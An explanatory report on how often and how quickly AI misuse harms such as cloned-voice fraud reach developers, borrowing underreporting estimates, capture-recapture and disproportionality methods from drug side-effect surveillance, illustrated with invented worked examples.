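# How much AI misuse is reported, and how long detection takes

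## What has to happen before a harm reaches a developer

People use AI systems to defraud, impersonate, harass and attack other people. This misuse differs from a system fault because the software works as its user intends, and the user intends to harm someone or break the law. The developer, the organisation that built the underlying AI model, can sometimes respond by closing an account, blocking a kind of request or changing the next model, but only after it learns of the harm. Little is known about how often or how quickly developers learn of such harms. Drug safety researchers have a similar problem and have been measuring it for much longer.

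A newspaper or public catalogue may record a harm, an authority such as the police may receive a report of it, and the developer may learn of it. Any of these can happen without the other two.

### From the victim to the model

In an invented case, Ingrid, a retired bookkeeper, answers the phone on 3 March and hears what sounds like her grandson crying. The caller says he has caused a car accident and needs $6,000 for a lawyer before the evening, so she sends it. A fraudster had used an AI program to clone the grandson's voice from half a minute of audio in his holiday videos.

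Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, and someone has to recognise it as an AI harm. A record of it must be created and survive. The record must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

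Ingrid detects the fraud that same evening, when she rings her grandson and finds him at home. Recognizing that AI was used is harder, because the line was poor, the call lasted only four minutes, and an accomplice who was good at imitating voices could also have made the call. Her phone kept the number and the length of the call but no sound, and her bank kept a record of a transfer that looks like any other. She then has to tell someone, which most fraud victims never do. If she goes to the police on 5 March, the officer files the case as fraud by impersonation, and no database will pick it up unless a journalist hears of it.

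The funnel ends at a public database. For Ingrid's case to go on to a developer, the report must also reach someone who can act on it, and someone must name the model. The six filters don't include these steps, because a database can list a case as "AI voice scam" without naming a product. A developer can do little with such an entry, because it cannot search its logs for a call that may have involved any of a dozen voice programs.

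Naming the model takes evidence that Ingrid does not have, such as a recording or the fraudster's account with the voice service. Even the name of the service may not be enough, since the company that sells a voice app may have built it on another company's model. Research on incidents often traces them only as far as the seller. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matches AI incidents to American companies' securities filings, links each incident to the organisations that provided or deployed the system, but not to the maker of a component inside it. The fraudster may also have used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on a private computer, where the developer sees nothing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that users copied deepfake tools thousands of times on the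 code-sharing site GitHub before anyone could govern them, and that no single company controls the technology.

Whether a report arrives also depends on who set up the channel. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what designers of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what a report contains, who reports, by when, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. Ingrid's police force has settled most of this for fraud, but it has no arrangement for passing information to the maker of a voice model.

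The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1,000 people fall for cloned-voice calls. Half of them (500) realise that the call was a fraud and that a machine made the voice. Half of those (250) tell somebody. An investigator or journalist follows up 30% of these reports (75), and in 20% of those cases (15) the inquiry leads to a particular model and its developer hears of it. Developers therefore hear of only 1.5% of the original cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2), although none of the four rates is absurdly low. If every victim who recognised the fraud reported it, the result would rise only to 3%, whereas it would rise to 7.5% if every inquiry identified the model and its developer heard of it.

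Successive filters also change which harms get through. If one group of victims passes each of two filters 90% of the time and another group 10% of the time, 81% of the first group and 1% of the second remain after both, so a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about bias in general. They say the cases most likely to enter a database are sudden, dramatic and plainly about AI, with well-resourced, vocal victims who speak English. Slow or diffuse harms to people far from the English-language press mostly drop out. The 15 cases that reach the developer in the earlier example would therefore be a poor sample of the 1,000.

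### Fractions and lags

The reporting fraction is the number of reported harms divided by all harms of that kind, and the underreporting rate is one minus that fraction. Neither number is meaningful without specifying who received the report. In the invented example, 25% of all harms are reported to someone, and 1.5% of all harms reach the developer.

The detection lag is the time from the start of the harm until the developer, or another named body, learns of it. The publication lag is the time until the harm appears in a public record. Ingrid's police force has a detection lag of two days. If a journalist calls the developer on 10 June and publishes on 20 June, the developer's detection lag is 99 days and the publication lag is 109. If the developer had noticed the fraudster's account in its own logs on 4 March, its detection lag would have been one day, and people outside the company might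 never have known. Public records are therefore a weak guide to what companies know. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings from before and after the event, the companies reported fewer than 2% in those filings.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and editors compile largely from news articles, publishes the time between an incident and the first report about it, a measure close to publication lag. Abraham and colleagues used the same database to calculate such delays, and found a mean of 170 days for self-driving vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean far above the typical case but hardly move a median. Deepfakes also often do their damage in public, where a reporter can see them the same day, whereas a phone call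 to a pensioner is private.

Many records do not show when the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues had no start date for 865 of their 1,901 incidents, so they used the date under which a database lists the case. Every average lag also leaves out the harms that never surfaced, so the average can be short even if only a tiny fraction of harms is reported.

### Why recent months look too good

Late reports distort any chart that ends in the present. Suppose that 100 reportable harms occur every month, and that 40 are reported in the same month, 30 in the next month, 20 in the month after that and 10 in the third month. An analyst who counts at the end of June finds 100 cases for March, 90 for April, 70 for May and 40 for June. The chart shows a steep fall even though the number of harms is constant, because some reports for the later months have not yet arrived.

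If the pattern of delay is stable, the analyst can correct the count for each recent month by dividing it by the share of that month's reports that should have arrived by now. A count of 40 divided by 0.4 gives 100 again. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. Abraham and colleagues applied it to the last six months of their self-driving data and the last four months of their deepfake data, choosing windows long enough to cover 95% of the delays they had observed.

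The correction fails when the delays change, and in AI databases the delays depend partly on what the editors have time to do. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and warns that some came from recent news and others from working through older reporting. In autumn 2025 the same database added an investment fraud that, according to press reports, had started around 2020, a delay too long for a four-month or six-month window to account for.

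### Counts and rates

Even a complete and punctual list of reports would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count runs together: how often harm occurs per use, how much use there is (the exposure), and how readily people notice and report. As a rough formula,

recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting fraction.

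If the count doubles, any one of the three factors may have doubled, or all of them may have risen by about a quarter. Booth (2026) accurately wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the number of people using chatbots and image generators also grew very fast in those years, as did the number of journalists covering these tools.

The number of harms can rise while the rate falls, as self-driving cars show, because their mileage is tracked. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in the United States that fitted their criteria in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the error would have to be very large for the rate to have risen. They get a similar result, on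 much weaker evidence, for conversations in which American users raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. Harmful or inadequate responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share of these responses fell from 60% to 33%. That estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other company's chatbot.

The denominator of an incident rate has to fit the question. The OECD, whose AI incidents monitor gathers news reports automatically, says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by news coverage removes some of the effect of press interest, but it does not give the risk per use. The right denominator is especially hard to find for misuse, because fraudsters do not disclose how many people they called and most failed attempts go unreported.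 Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using the number of people who might be called instead of the number who were called, which they consider a weak substitute.

Aviation safety reporting has long had this limit. NASA collects voluntary reports of safety problems from people in aviation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA says these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of problems or a stable trend.

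### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Calculating the fraction of harms that are reported requires knowing the total number of harms, including unreported ones. Researchers have a few ways to estimate that total.

The simplest way to estimate how many cases a list misses is to compare it with a fuller one. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates with The Guardian's list of people killed by police in 2015, which the newspaper had compiled mostly from local news. Of the 1,086 deaths on the list, official statistics based on the certificates attributed 487, or 45%, to police. The state had recorded the other deaths too, but usually the coroner or medical examiner had not mentioned the police on the form, so the case was lost at the filter that Mengesha and colleagues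 call attribution. A bank that files Ingrid's loss as an ordinary transfer creates the same kind of gap.

Where no fuller list of cases exists, a survey can be used to estimate the total. If 50 of 10,000 randomly chosen adults have lost money to a cloned voice and 10 of those 50 told the police, then 20% of the victims reported it to the police. Surveys can include people who were too ashamed to complain, and analysts can use them to scale up official complaint counts for fraud. However, victims who never realised that a machine was speaking are not counted, because they answer no.

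Capture–recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists, without a survey. Suppose a police unit has a list of 200 cloned-voice frauds, a consumer charity has a list of 150, and 30 cases appear on both. The police had 30 of the charity's 150 cases, so they seem to catch one case in five. If 200 cases are a fifth of the total, the total is 1,000. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) derives the general formula, which multiplies the two list lengths and divides by the overlap: 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

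| | On the charity's list | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on the police list | 120 | 680 (estimated) | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The two bodies together know of 170 + 120 + 30 = 320 cases, so their combined reporting fraction is 32%. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two disease registers, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. With the invented numbers, that version gives 978 cases and a 95% confidence interval from about 700 to 1,256, so the total is only a rough estimate.

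That interval accounts only for chance. The method also depends on four assumptions, set out in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*: the population is closed, the analyst can reliably match cases between the lists, the lists are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Matching could easily fail with AI misuse, because the police may have the victim's name and a company only the offender's account. If 10 of the 30 shared cases go unmatched for that reason, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 1,500.

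Dependence between lists usually has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. If the police unit and the charity both find cases by reading the same newspapers, they will keep finding the same ones, and the overlap might be 75 instead of 30. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 75 = 400 cases. The two bodies know of 275, so they appear to have caught 69% of the total, but the real total is still 1,000. The frauds that no newspaper covered are missing from both lists, and the large overlap makes it look as if there were few of them. If the two lists were identical, the formula would give an estimate of no missing cases. AI incident counts are prone to this error because the main public databases draw on much the same news. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly identical cases in the news-based lists of police killings, which is one reason to compare such a list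 with death certificates rather than with another news-based list.

Wrongly assuming that two lists are independent can cause a large error. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics made that assumption when it used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011. For one list, 26 states had found cases solely through public media, and Lum and Ball argue that a killing prominent enough for the press was also more likely to be on the other list. They borrowed the degree of dependence from studies of killings in five other countries and estimated about 10,000 deaths. The two lists together held 5,324 deaths, so the combined reporting fraction drops from 72% to about 53%. The reliability of the lower figure depends on whether American lists overlap in the way that lists from Colombia or Syria do, and two lists alone are not enough to determine that.

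A third list lets the analyst estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, use four kinds of source (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and allow for the media repeating what governments announce. They estimate that the available records contain 53–72% of the deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, but 62–81% of the deaths, because incidents with few victims were the most likely to go unrecorded. Fraud against one person at a time would count among the small incidents. Adding more lists still can't account for victims who had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as Ingrid if she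 had never rung her grandson back.

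## Voluntary reports of drug side effects

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended response to a drug at a normal dose. Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, too few to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators usually learn of such reactions later, when a doctor or patient suspects the drug and sends in a report. This is called spontaneous reporting because the regulator waits for reports instead of looking for cases.

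### Who reports to whom

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, counts more than 1.3 million reports since 1963. Members of the public are now the largest group of contributors.

Anyone can send a Yellow Card online, by app or by post. In *The Yellow Card scheme*, MHRA asks for reports of every serious suspected reaction to an established drug. It also asks for reports of mild reactions to new drugs under extra monitoring, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet. Reporters need only suspect that the drug was the cause. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* lists four critical items: the suspected drug, the suspected reaction, details of the patient and details of the reporter. For a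 vaccine, the agency also wants the brand and batch number. A patient can copy most of this from the box, but Ingrid, the invented victim of a cloned voice, had no equivalent source of details.

In the United Kingdom, *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) require drug companies to report a serious suspected reaction to the regulator within 15 days of learning of it, and a non-serious one within 90 days. According to MHRA's *Send and receive information on adverse drug reactions (ADRs)*, the agency also sends the reports it receives to the company that holds the licence for the suspected drug, so a doctor's report reaches the maker even if the doctor does not know who the maker is.

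On 11 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved the data from its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) into the new FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Before the change, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. AEMS also displays reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA now publishes reports as they arrive instead of once a quarter, which shortens the publication lag but not the time a report takes to reach the agency.

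Doctors and patients in the United States can report side effects to either the drug's manufacturer or the FDA, but most reports go to the manufacturer first. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, puts the manufacturers' share at about 85%. A researcher whom Andrews quotes says only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went directly to the FDA in 2013, which implies an even higher share for manufacturers.

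eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the federal rule, tells companies what to do next. They have 15 calendar days to forward any report that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect and events of similar gravity. "Unexpected" means that the drug's label does not list the reaction, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. Other reports can wait for a periodic filing, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. The duty applies whether or not the company believes its drug was to blame, and it extends to harm from overdose and drug abuse. A full report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, the lot number, and whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when they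 resumed it.

The 15 days begin when the company receives the information. If a patient falls ill in January and writes to the company in June, the detection lag is five months even if the company forwards the letter within the deadline.

### The 94% estimate

The best-known measure of how many side effects these systems miss comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). Hazell and Shakir searched for every study that gave a numerical estimate of underreporting, and found 37 studies from 12 countries, with 43 estimates. Each estimate relied on a more intensive search for reactions, and gave the percentage of the reactions found that had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system.

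In one such search, in English general practice, researchers used prescription records to identify all patients who had received certain newly marketed drugs. They sent the prescribing doctors questionnaires asking what had happened to each patient, which events the doctor suspected were reactions to the drug, and which of those the doctor had reported. The reporting rate was the share of these suspected reactions that doctors had reported.

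The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. Even within that middle half, the implied number of reactions varies ninefold. If a regulator holds 1,000 reports, there were about 5,600 reactions at an underreporting rate of 82%, about 17,000 at 94%, and 50,000 at 98%.

In general practice, serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported. In the five of ten studies that allowed a comparison, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, meaning that 5% and 20% were reported. Hospital reporting was no better for serious reactions, with a median underreporting rate still at 95% in five of the eight hospital studies. Another 19 studies each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and their median underreporting rate was 85%.

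The intensive searches also miss cases. If a doctor attributes dizziness caused by a drug to the patient's age, the case will appear on neither the questionnaire nor a Yellow Card, and the calculated rate will be too low. The searches can also make the rate too high by counting illnesses that the drug did not cause, which did not need to be reported to the regulator.

### Why 94% is no constant

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, is often fatal and hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years, or about 27, were reported to the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian hospital that had filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

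Part of this gap may come from who received the reports. The Canadian figure counts reports to a national authority. Another of the Australian studies looked at severe allergic reactions to antibiotics and similar drugs, and its 43.7% is the share of cases reported to the hospital's own system, which may not have been passed on to a national authority.

Side effects of vaccines in the United States are reported much more often than the 94% would suggest. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) cites earlier work in which VAERS captured 47% of cases of intussusception, a folding of the bowel, after rotavirus vaccine, and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine. Both illnesses have dramatic symptoms that soon bring the patient to a doctor, who will probably ask about recent vaccinations. The share reported may have been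 higher still for severe allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* finds that the rates in two large reporting databases agree well with rates from population studies. However, some unconfirmed cases among the reports could have made up for real cases that nobody reported.

Two eye drops from the Mexican company Laboratorios Sophia are at the other extreme. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for the company, counted 75 voluntarily reported reactions to its glaucoma drops, against sales of 195 million daily doses. They also had data on 246 Peruvian patients who used the drops and were phoned three times about side effects. Those patients had 94 reactions in 14,760 daily doses. That is about 64 reactions per 10,000 doses, compared with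 0.0038 in the voluntary reports, so the reporting fraction was 0.006%. For the company's artificial tears it was 0.004%. Sales only approximate use, and a few hundred patients are a small basis for such a precise ratio. The fraction is probably so small mainly because all 94 reactions were mild and 76 were eye irritation, which few people would report to a drug company.

| Harm | Who received the report | Reporting fraction |
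|---|---|---|
| Reactions in general (Hazell and Shakir) | Local, regional or national system | 6% (median) |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | National programme | 4% |
| Severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, Australia | The hospital's own system | 43.7% |
| Intussusception after rotavirus vaccine, United States | VAERS | 47% |
| Polio from the oral vaccine, United States | VAERS | 68% |
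| Mild reactions to glaucoma drops, Latin America | The manufacturer | 0.006% |

British officials have given different answers about what share of suspected drug reactions is reported. In 2004 a health minister told Parliament that about 5–10% of all suspected reactions reached the Yellow Card scheme, and estimated that general practitioners reported 30–50% of serious reactions not yet on the label (Hansard, 2004). In May 2019, MHRA's *Yellow Card* gave reporting rates of 10% for serious reactions and 2–4% for the rest, and the agency later added a warning not to apply these figures to COVID-19 vaccines. When a member of the public asked for the vaccine figure in 2022, the MHRA (2022) replied that the true rate was unknown and that nobody could calculate it for any medicine. That answer fits the evidence best, because each measured rate applies only to one kind of harm, one group of reporters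 and one period.

Most of the measurements are also old. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most underreporting studies are out of date, because companies now have wider duties and patients report far more than they did. Most of those studies looked at reporting by professionals, so the share of reactions that patients report is less well known.

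### Why doctors and patients stay silent

Aung and colleagues summarise a review of 50 studies on why health professionals fail to report side effects. Ignorance of the requirements came up in 95% of the studies, lethargy in 77%, reluctance to report a mere suspicion in 72%, and fear, for example of a lawsuit, in only 24%. In another study, doctors' reasons for not reporting were that the reaction was already well known (75.6%), that it was too trivial (71.1%), and that they were unsure whether the drug had caused it (66.3%).

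Among these reasons, uncertainty does more harm than a doctor's decision not to report a rash that is already on the label. The regulator loses little from the missing rash report, but nobody can be sure about a reaction that medicine has not yet described, and the system exists to find those reactions. Doctors do seem to prioritise to some extent. In the same study, the estimated likelihood of a report was 81.1% for a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. Questionnaires probably overstate how often busy people report, though, and the British estimate for serious reactions missing from the label is much lower, at 30–50%.

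There is less evidence on why patients do not report side effects. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not report because they did not recognise the reaction, did not know that they could report it, or did not know how. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study. Others believed that only safe drugs reach the market, thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or had already recovered. Some complained that they never heard what the authorities had done with earlier reports.

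In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report side effects. The surveys may underestimate how many patients don't report, since people who ignore a questionnaire about side effects may well ignore a reporting form too. None of the 13 studies described the people who declined to take part.

### More reports without more harm

The reporting fraction depends on what people know and whether they feel like reporting, so publicity can change it quickly. If a television programme about a drug raises the fraction from 5% to 15%, the regulator receives three times as many reports even though the number of harmed patients is the same.

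Something similar happened in Britain during the COVID-19 vaccinations. The government advertised the Yellow Card scheme in vaccination leaflets, on social media and in televised briefings, and the MHRA noticed that reports about other drugs and vaccines increased as well. This was most likely because more people had heard of the scheme. Reports can also drop for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2018 general practitioners sent 4% fewer Yellow Cards than the year before and community pharmacists sent 14% fewer, and the MHRA responded by asking them to report more.

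Changes in the law can affect the number of reports more than publicity does. Dubrall and colleagues divided German reports by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription, so that growth in drug use would not distort the trend. The rate more than doubled, from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 until 2020, and nearly all the growth came from consumers with non-serious complaints. Since November 2017, European law has required companies to pass such complaints to the European database, which Dubrall and colleagues consider the most likely cause. Companies had presumably been receiving many of these complaints before then without the authorities knowing about them.

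### From the first case to a warning

When side effects are reported, the first steps can be quick. In an Australian study that Aung and colleagues cite, half of the reports of severe skin reactions came within 12 days of the first symptoms. Reports of other reactions came sooner, because severe skin reactions are hard to diagnose.

Companies then add their own delay. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined more than 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. About 90% arrived within the 15-day limit. The other 10%, about 160,000 reports, were late. Reports that involved a death were more likely to be late. According to Andrews, almost 6% of them took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the others.

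Under the rule, companies should report the information as they received it and can send follow-up reports later, so the extra time needed to investigate a death does little to justify a delay. The true delays may also be longer than the data suggest, because the companies themselves record the date they received a report and decide whether it counts as serious. The FDA has sent warning letters over both practices.

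Even so, these delays are short compared with the years that pass before a regulator acts. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later issued a safety communication or added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, or the drug left the market. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

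*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured the time from the first report of a reaction to the drug's first withdrawal in any country because of it. The median was six years, and the middle half of the cases took between one and 15 years. For these drugs, much of the delay came after somebody had described the harm. One report rarely justifies taking a drug from patients who benefit from it, and regulators spend the time collecting further cases, commissioning studies and arguing with the manufacturer.

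Waiting for more evidence before acting on a suspected side effect can avoid restrictions that are later reversed, as happened with the diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA heavily restricted it in 2010, when a study had connected the drug with 47,000 heart attacks, strokes and heart failures. In 2013 the agency concluded that the drug did not raise the risk to the heart and lifted the special restrictions.

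Like any average lag, these medians leave out cases that nobody has recognised yet. According to the University of Leeds' *How do you report adverse drug reactions?*, aspirin had been on sale for about eight decades before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare childhood illness that damages the brain and liver.

### What a small share of cases can reveal

The British minister who gave Parliament the 5–10% estimate added that a monitoring system can still find new and important hazards despite underreporting. The arithmetic supports this for some kinds of harm.

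Suppose that a million people take a new drug and one in 10,000, or 100 people, develop toxic epidermal necrolysis. If only 6% of cases are reported, the regulator receives six reports. A trial with 3,000 participants would probably have seen no cases, since the expected number is 0.3. Without the drug, a million people would have only one or two cases a year, so six reports naming the same new drug are very hard to explain by chance. The regulator has good reason to investigate, even though it does not know whether the true number is 50 or 500.

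Voluntary reporting misses some kinds of reaction more than others, which makes the reports that do arrive more useful. In the voluntary reports on the glaucoma drops, 19 of 75 reactions were absent from the product information, compared with three of 94 among the patients who received phone calls. The voluntary reports also included 36 kinds of reaction, while the calls found 11. The calls were a far better measure of how often the drops sting, but with only 246 patients they had little chance of finding anything rare, whereas the voluntary reports drew on everyone who bought the drops in 13 countries.

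Case reports were also the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. Reports can also lead to action short of withdrawal. In 2024–25 the MHRA assessed more than 101,000 reports of side effects from medicines. It credits Yellow Cards from the year to November 2025 with results including advice on the risk of pancreatitis with weight-loss drugs and the recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol. The total number of people with a mislabelled packet hardly mattered for the recall, because the reports identified the product and the batch.

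The same system does badly when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. If the million patients are middle-aged, several thousand of them will have a heart attack within a year even without the drug. If the drug adds 100 more, no single doctor has reason to suspect it, because age, smoking or blood pressure could plausibly explain each heart attack. Even if doctors reported every heart attack, the extra 100 would be hard to detect without comparing these patients with similar patients who had not taken the drug.

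## Finding a signal when most cases are missing

Regulators receive far too many reports for one person to compare, and most patterns are harder to spot than six reports of skin coming away in sheets after patients took the same new drug. Regulators therefore screen their databases with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A high result is called a signal. It justifies an investigation but does not prove that the product caused the harm.

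The test uses only the reports themselves. It does not require the number of users or the number of unreported cases, which are both usually unknown for AI misuse.

### The table of reports

Suppose an authority holds 2,000 reports of AI misuse, each naming the system involved. Of these, 200 name system X, and 30 of those 200 concern fraud with a cloned voice. Of the 1,800 reports about other systems, 100 concern voice-clone fraud.

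| | Voice-clone fraud | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 100 | d = 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Total | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 15% ÷ 5.6% = 2.7.

The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead, here 30 to 170 for system X and 100 to 1,700 for the others:

(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = (30 × 1,700)/(170 × 100) = 3.0.

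Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues give the usual thresholds in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (2024). A proportional ratio counts as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports, and has a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. An odds ratio counts if it rests on at least three reports (some analysts require five) and its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. System X passes both tests, with a chi-square of about 25 and an interval from 1.9 to 4.6.

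An odds ratio describes the mix of harms in the reports, so a ratio of 3.0 does not mean that system X is three times as dangerous as its competitors. If X caused five times as much harm of every kind per user, its mix would be the same as everyone else's and the ratio would be 1. Cutroneo and colleagues report that researchers who compared such ratios with risks measured in epidemiological studies found only a weak to moderate correlation. They also cite a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or ranked drugs by safety, which the method cannot do.

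### Ratios based on few reports

When very few reports of a certain harm are expected for a certain product, a single mistaken report can make the ratio of observed to expected reports very large. For example, if a database is expected to contain 0.01 such reports and one arrives, the observed count is 100 times the expected count.

Bayesian measures deal with this by pulling ratios based on few reports towards 1. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, so it rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. For system X, the expected number of voice-clone reports is 200 × 130 / 2,000 = 13. The observed number is 30, which gives a ratio of 2.3 and an information component of 1.2.

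A common version, used in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*, adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts before dividing. System X's ratio barely changes, falling from 2.31 to 2.26 (30.5/13.5), while the ratio for the single report with an expected count of 0.01 falls from 100 to 2.9 (1.5/0.51). Analysts then take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio and require the lower limit of its 95% interval to be above zero. System X passes, with a lower limit of about 0.6, and the single report fails by a wide margin.

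The empirical Bayes geometric mean also starts from observed and expected counts, but it sets the amount of shrinkage from the data rather than in advance. The algorithm uses the ratios for all drug-reaction pairs in the database to estimate how much they typically vary, then combines that estimate with the reports on each pair. A pair with hundreds of reports keeps nearly its own ratio, while a pair with two reports ends up close to the typical ratio for the database. The usual threshold is a lower limit of at least 2 on a 90% interval. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* describes it as the FDA's primary algorithm for detecting signals.

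*Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* uses all four measures together because the two simple ratios are more sensitive early on and the Bayesian ones work better with sparse reports. The choice of measure may matter less than this suggests, since the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites comparisons in which different measures performed about equally well once the thresholds had been chosen properly. Thresholds that are too low overwhelm staff with false signals, while thresholds that are too high cause them to find real reactions late or never. The agency prefers to limit false signals by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a real reaction may raise the risk only slightly.

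### Why the missing reports can cancel out

Disproportionality analysis can work even when nearly all cases go unreported, if the chance of a report is a system factor multiplied by a harm factor. The system factor covers whatever makes people more or less likely to report any harm from a given system, such as a famous name or an easy complaint form. The harm factor covers whatever makes them more or less likely to report a given harm from any system, such as shame at having been fooled.

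In the table below, people are half as likely to report a harm from the other systems as from X, and half as likely to report voice-clone fraud as other harms. The true numbers of harms are hypothetical, chosen to produce the same 2,000 reports as before.

| | True cases | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud, system X | 600 | 1 × 5% = 5% | 30 |
| Other harms, system X | 1,700 | 1 × 10% = 10% | 170 |
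| Voice-clone fraud, other systems | 4,000 | 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% | 100 |
| Other harms, other systems | 34,000 | 0.5 × 10% = 5% | 1,700 |

About 5% of the 40,300 cases led to a report, close to the typical figure for drug reactions. The odds ratio among the true cases is still (600 × 34,000)/(1,700 × 4,000) = 3.0, the same as in the reports, because each system factor and each harm factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of ad/bc, so they all cancel. The proportional ratio does not fully cancel them, so it is 2.5 among the true cases and 2.7 in the reports. This error is small here but grows when the harm in question is common. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for the odds ratio on related grounds.

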